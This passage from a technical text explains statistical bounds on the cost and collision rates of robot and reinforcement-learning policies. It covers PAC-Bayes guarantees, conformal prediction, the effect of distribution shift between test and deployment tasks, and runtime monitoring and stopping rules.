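Before seeing any data, the developer chooses a probability distribution $P_0$ over policies, called the *prior*. After training on $N$ environments, the developer has a new distribution $P$ and deploys a policy drawn from it. For costs between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \beta$,

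$$\text{expected cost on new environments} \;\le\; \text{training cost} + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\beta)}{2N}} .$$

The relative entropy $D(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far training moved away from the prior. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over $m$ policies and training selects one, it equals $\ln m$, the same term as in the correction for testing $m$ candidates. The bound is tighter when training barely has to adjust the policy. It assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, and it covers the average over $P$, so a single network drawn from $P$ may do worse.

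Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground robot that steers between cylinders using a depth sensor. Training produced a distribution over 50 simple steering rules. The bounds hold with 99% confidence.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

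The guarantee is useful even with 100 environments. A more flexible rule with ten parameters did better in practice, colliding in about 7.5% of runs after training on 100 environments, but its guarantee was weaker, a collision rate of at most 22.4%. A neural network for grasping objects, trained on 2,000 objects, had a guaranteed success rate of at least 70.6%.

They also trained a steering policy for a drone, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% from 1,000 simulated environments. The policy succeeded in 18 of 20 hardware trials. This is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since 20 trials with that result only show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above about 72%. The theorem also doesn't cover the step from simulation to hardware.

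Majumdar and colleagues' formulation allows policies that use a history of measurements, so a developer could treat a whole deployment run as one trial of an in-context policy. It would be harder to find a prior close enough to a large trained network to keep the relative entropy small.

### Bounds for the next run or the next task

A user who gets one run may care more about its cost than about the mean. *Conformal prediction* can bound that cost. With 99 test runs and one future run under the same conditions, the future run is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so with probability at least 95% its average cost is no higher than the 95th lowest in the test. This bound holds without an upper limit on cost or a model of the environment. However, the 95% is an average over random variation in both the test runs and the future run, and the bound doesn't limit how bad the remaining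 5% can be.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to tasks that never end, where nobody can observe a complete return. The method approximates returns by combining shortened runs with a learned prediction of the rest. It also works with data from another policy, through weighted subsampling. The guarantee includes terms for errors in the learned model and in the estimated weights, so it is weaker than the one from the simple argument about ranks. In simulations such as Mountain Car, the method's intervals contained the true return more reliably than those of standard methods.

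*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) bounds a fixed policy's performance in new environments by testing it on a sample of environments with unknown transition probabilities. The method estimates each sampled environment from recorded runs and derives a lower bound on the policy's performance there. It then calculates an upper limit on the risk that the policy will perform worse than those bounds in a new environment. Leaving out the worst environments in the sample can improve the guaranteed performance but increases the stated risk.

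Testing each sampled task separately can bound the share of tasks on which the policy exceeds its budget on average, but it takes many more runs than bounding the mean cost over all tasks. Suppose a developer samples 100 layouts and wants to show that the policy's average cost is within budget on every one, with a margin of 1 on each. If each run costs between 0 and 50 and the total error probability is 5%, Hoeffding's bound requires about 9,500 runs per layout, or 950,000 altogether. If all the layouts pass, the rule of three then bounds the share of over-budget layouts at 3%, with a separate 5% chance of error.

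### When deployment tasks differ from test tasks

So far, the test tasks and the deployment tasks have come from the same distribution. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is always possible to pair a random test task with a random deployment task so that the two are identical with probability $1 - d$. When they differ, the mean costs differ by at most $b$. The mean cost in deployment is therefore at most

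$$\bar X_n + b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}} + b\,d .$$

With costs up to 50, the last term is $50d$. A distance of 0.1 adds 5 to the bound, and more test runs don't reduce this term. If the measured mean is 3 after 10,000 runs and the budget is 10, the developer can promise to meet the budget only if $d$ is at most about 0.13.

The shift from central to edge layouts in the tests of SCARED is an extreme case. Moeini and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that the distance $d$ between the two distributions tends to 1 as the shift strength $\alpha$ grows. At $d = 1$, the bound is at least 50, which was already known before the test.

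The proof covers the position of a single obstacle, and the experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$. With that value, the distance between the training and test distributions for one obstacle on the 9-by-9 grid is about 0.47. But a layout has 25 obstacles. If a program places them one by one on free cells, about 16 fall on the 36 cells nearest the start in training, and only 6 or 7 do in the test. Counting the obstacles on those cells almost always reveals which distribution a layout came from, so the distance between the distributions of whole layouts is about 0.99. The shift alone then adds 29.7 to the bound, and the cost of an episode on this grid is at most 30, so a developer could learn almost nothing about edge layouts from this bound, however many central layouts they tested.

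The policy may still do well there. SCARED kept nearly all its episodes within budget on the edge layouts. But the bound has to cover every policy with the same test results, including one that does well only near the centre. A developer who expects edge layouts can test on them. A test-based bound depends on the distance between the test tasks and the deployment tasks, not on how far either is from the training tasks.

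In practice, nobody knows $d$ for buildings the robot hasn't visited. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate the shift in one of their experiments because they designed both distributions, which differed only in the size of the obstacles. They bounded it by a relative entropy of 0.0819 and trained a policy for all shifts up to that size. With 10,000 environments, the collision rate was guaranteed to be at most 18.5%, and the actual rate on the larger obstacles was 8.0%.

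### What monitoring can add

Once the policy is running, its costs provide evidence about the tasks it actually encounters. Suppose the budget is 3 and the policy averages 13 per episode on a new site. Using Hoeffding's bound, an operator needs about 38 runs to be 95% confident that the mean is over budget. With 50 episodes per run, the robot will have exceeded the budget by a total of about 19,000 units by then. An operator who checks after every run also has many chances of a false alarm, so they have to divide the error probability among the checks, as a developer does among candidate policies.

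An alarm can react sooner if it predicts failure from what the robot does during a run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for such an alarm. The simplest version records the highest warning score from each successful run in a test set, then sets the threshold so that a new successful run has at most a chosen probability of triggering the alarm. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration data contain only successes. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the test runs, so it may not hold at sites unlike those tested, where the operator most needs the alarm.

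A rule that stops the robot needs no such assumption. On the dark grid with a budget of 2 and 50 episodes, an operator could switch the robot off at its 100th collision. The average cost over the 50 planned episodes then cannot exceed 2, on any layout and with any policy. This requires that the operator see each cost as it occurs and be able to stop the robot without causing further cost. The robot earns nothing after it stops, so the developer should include the rule in the tests that measure return.
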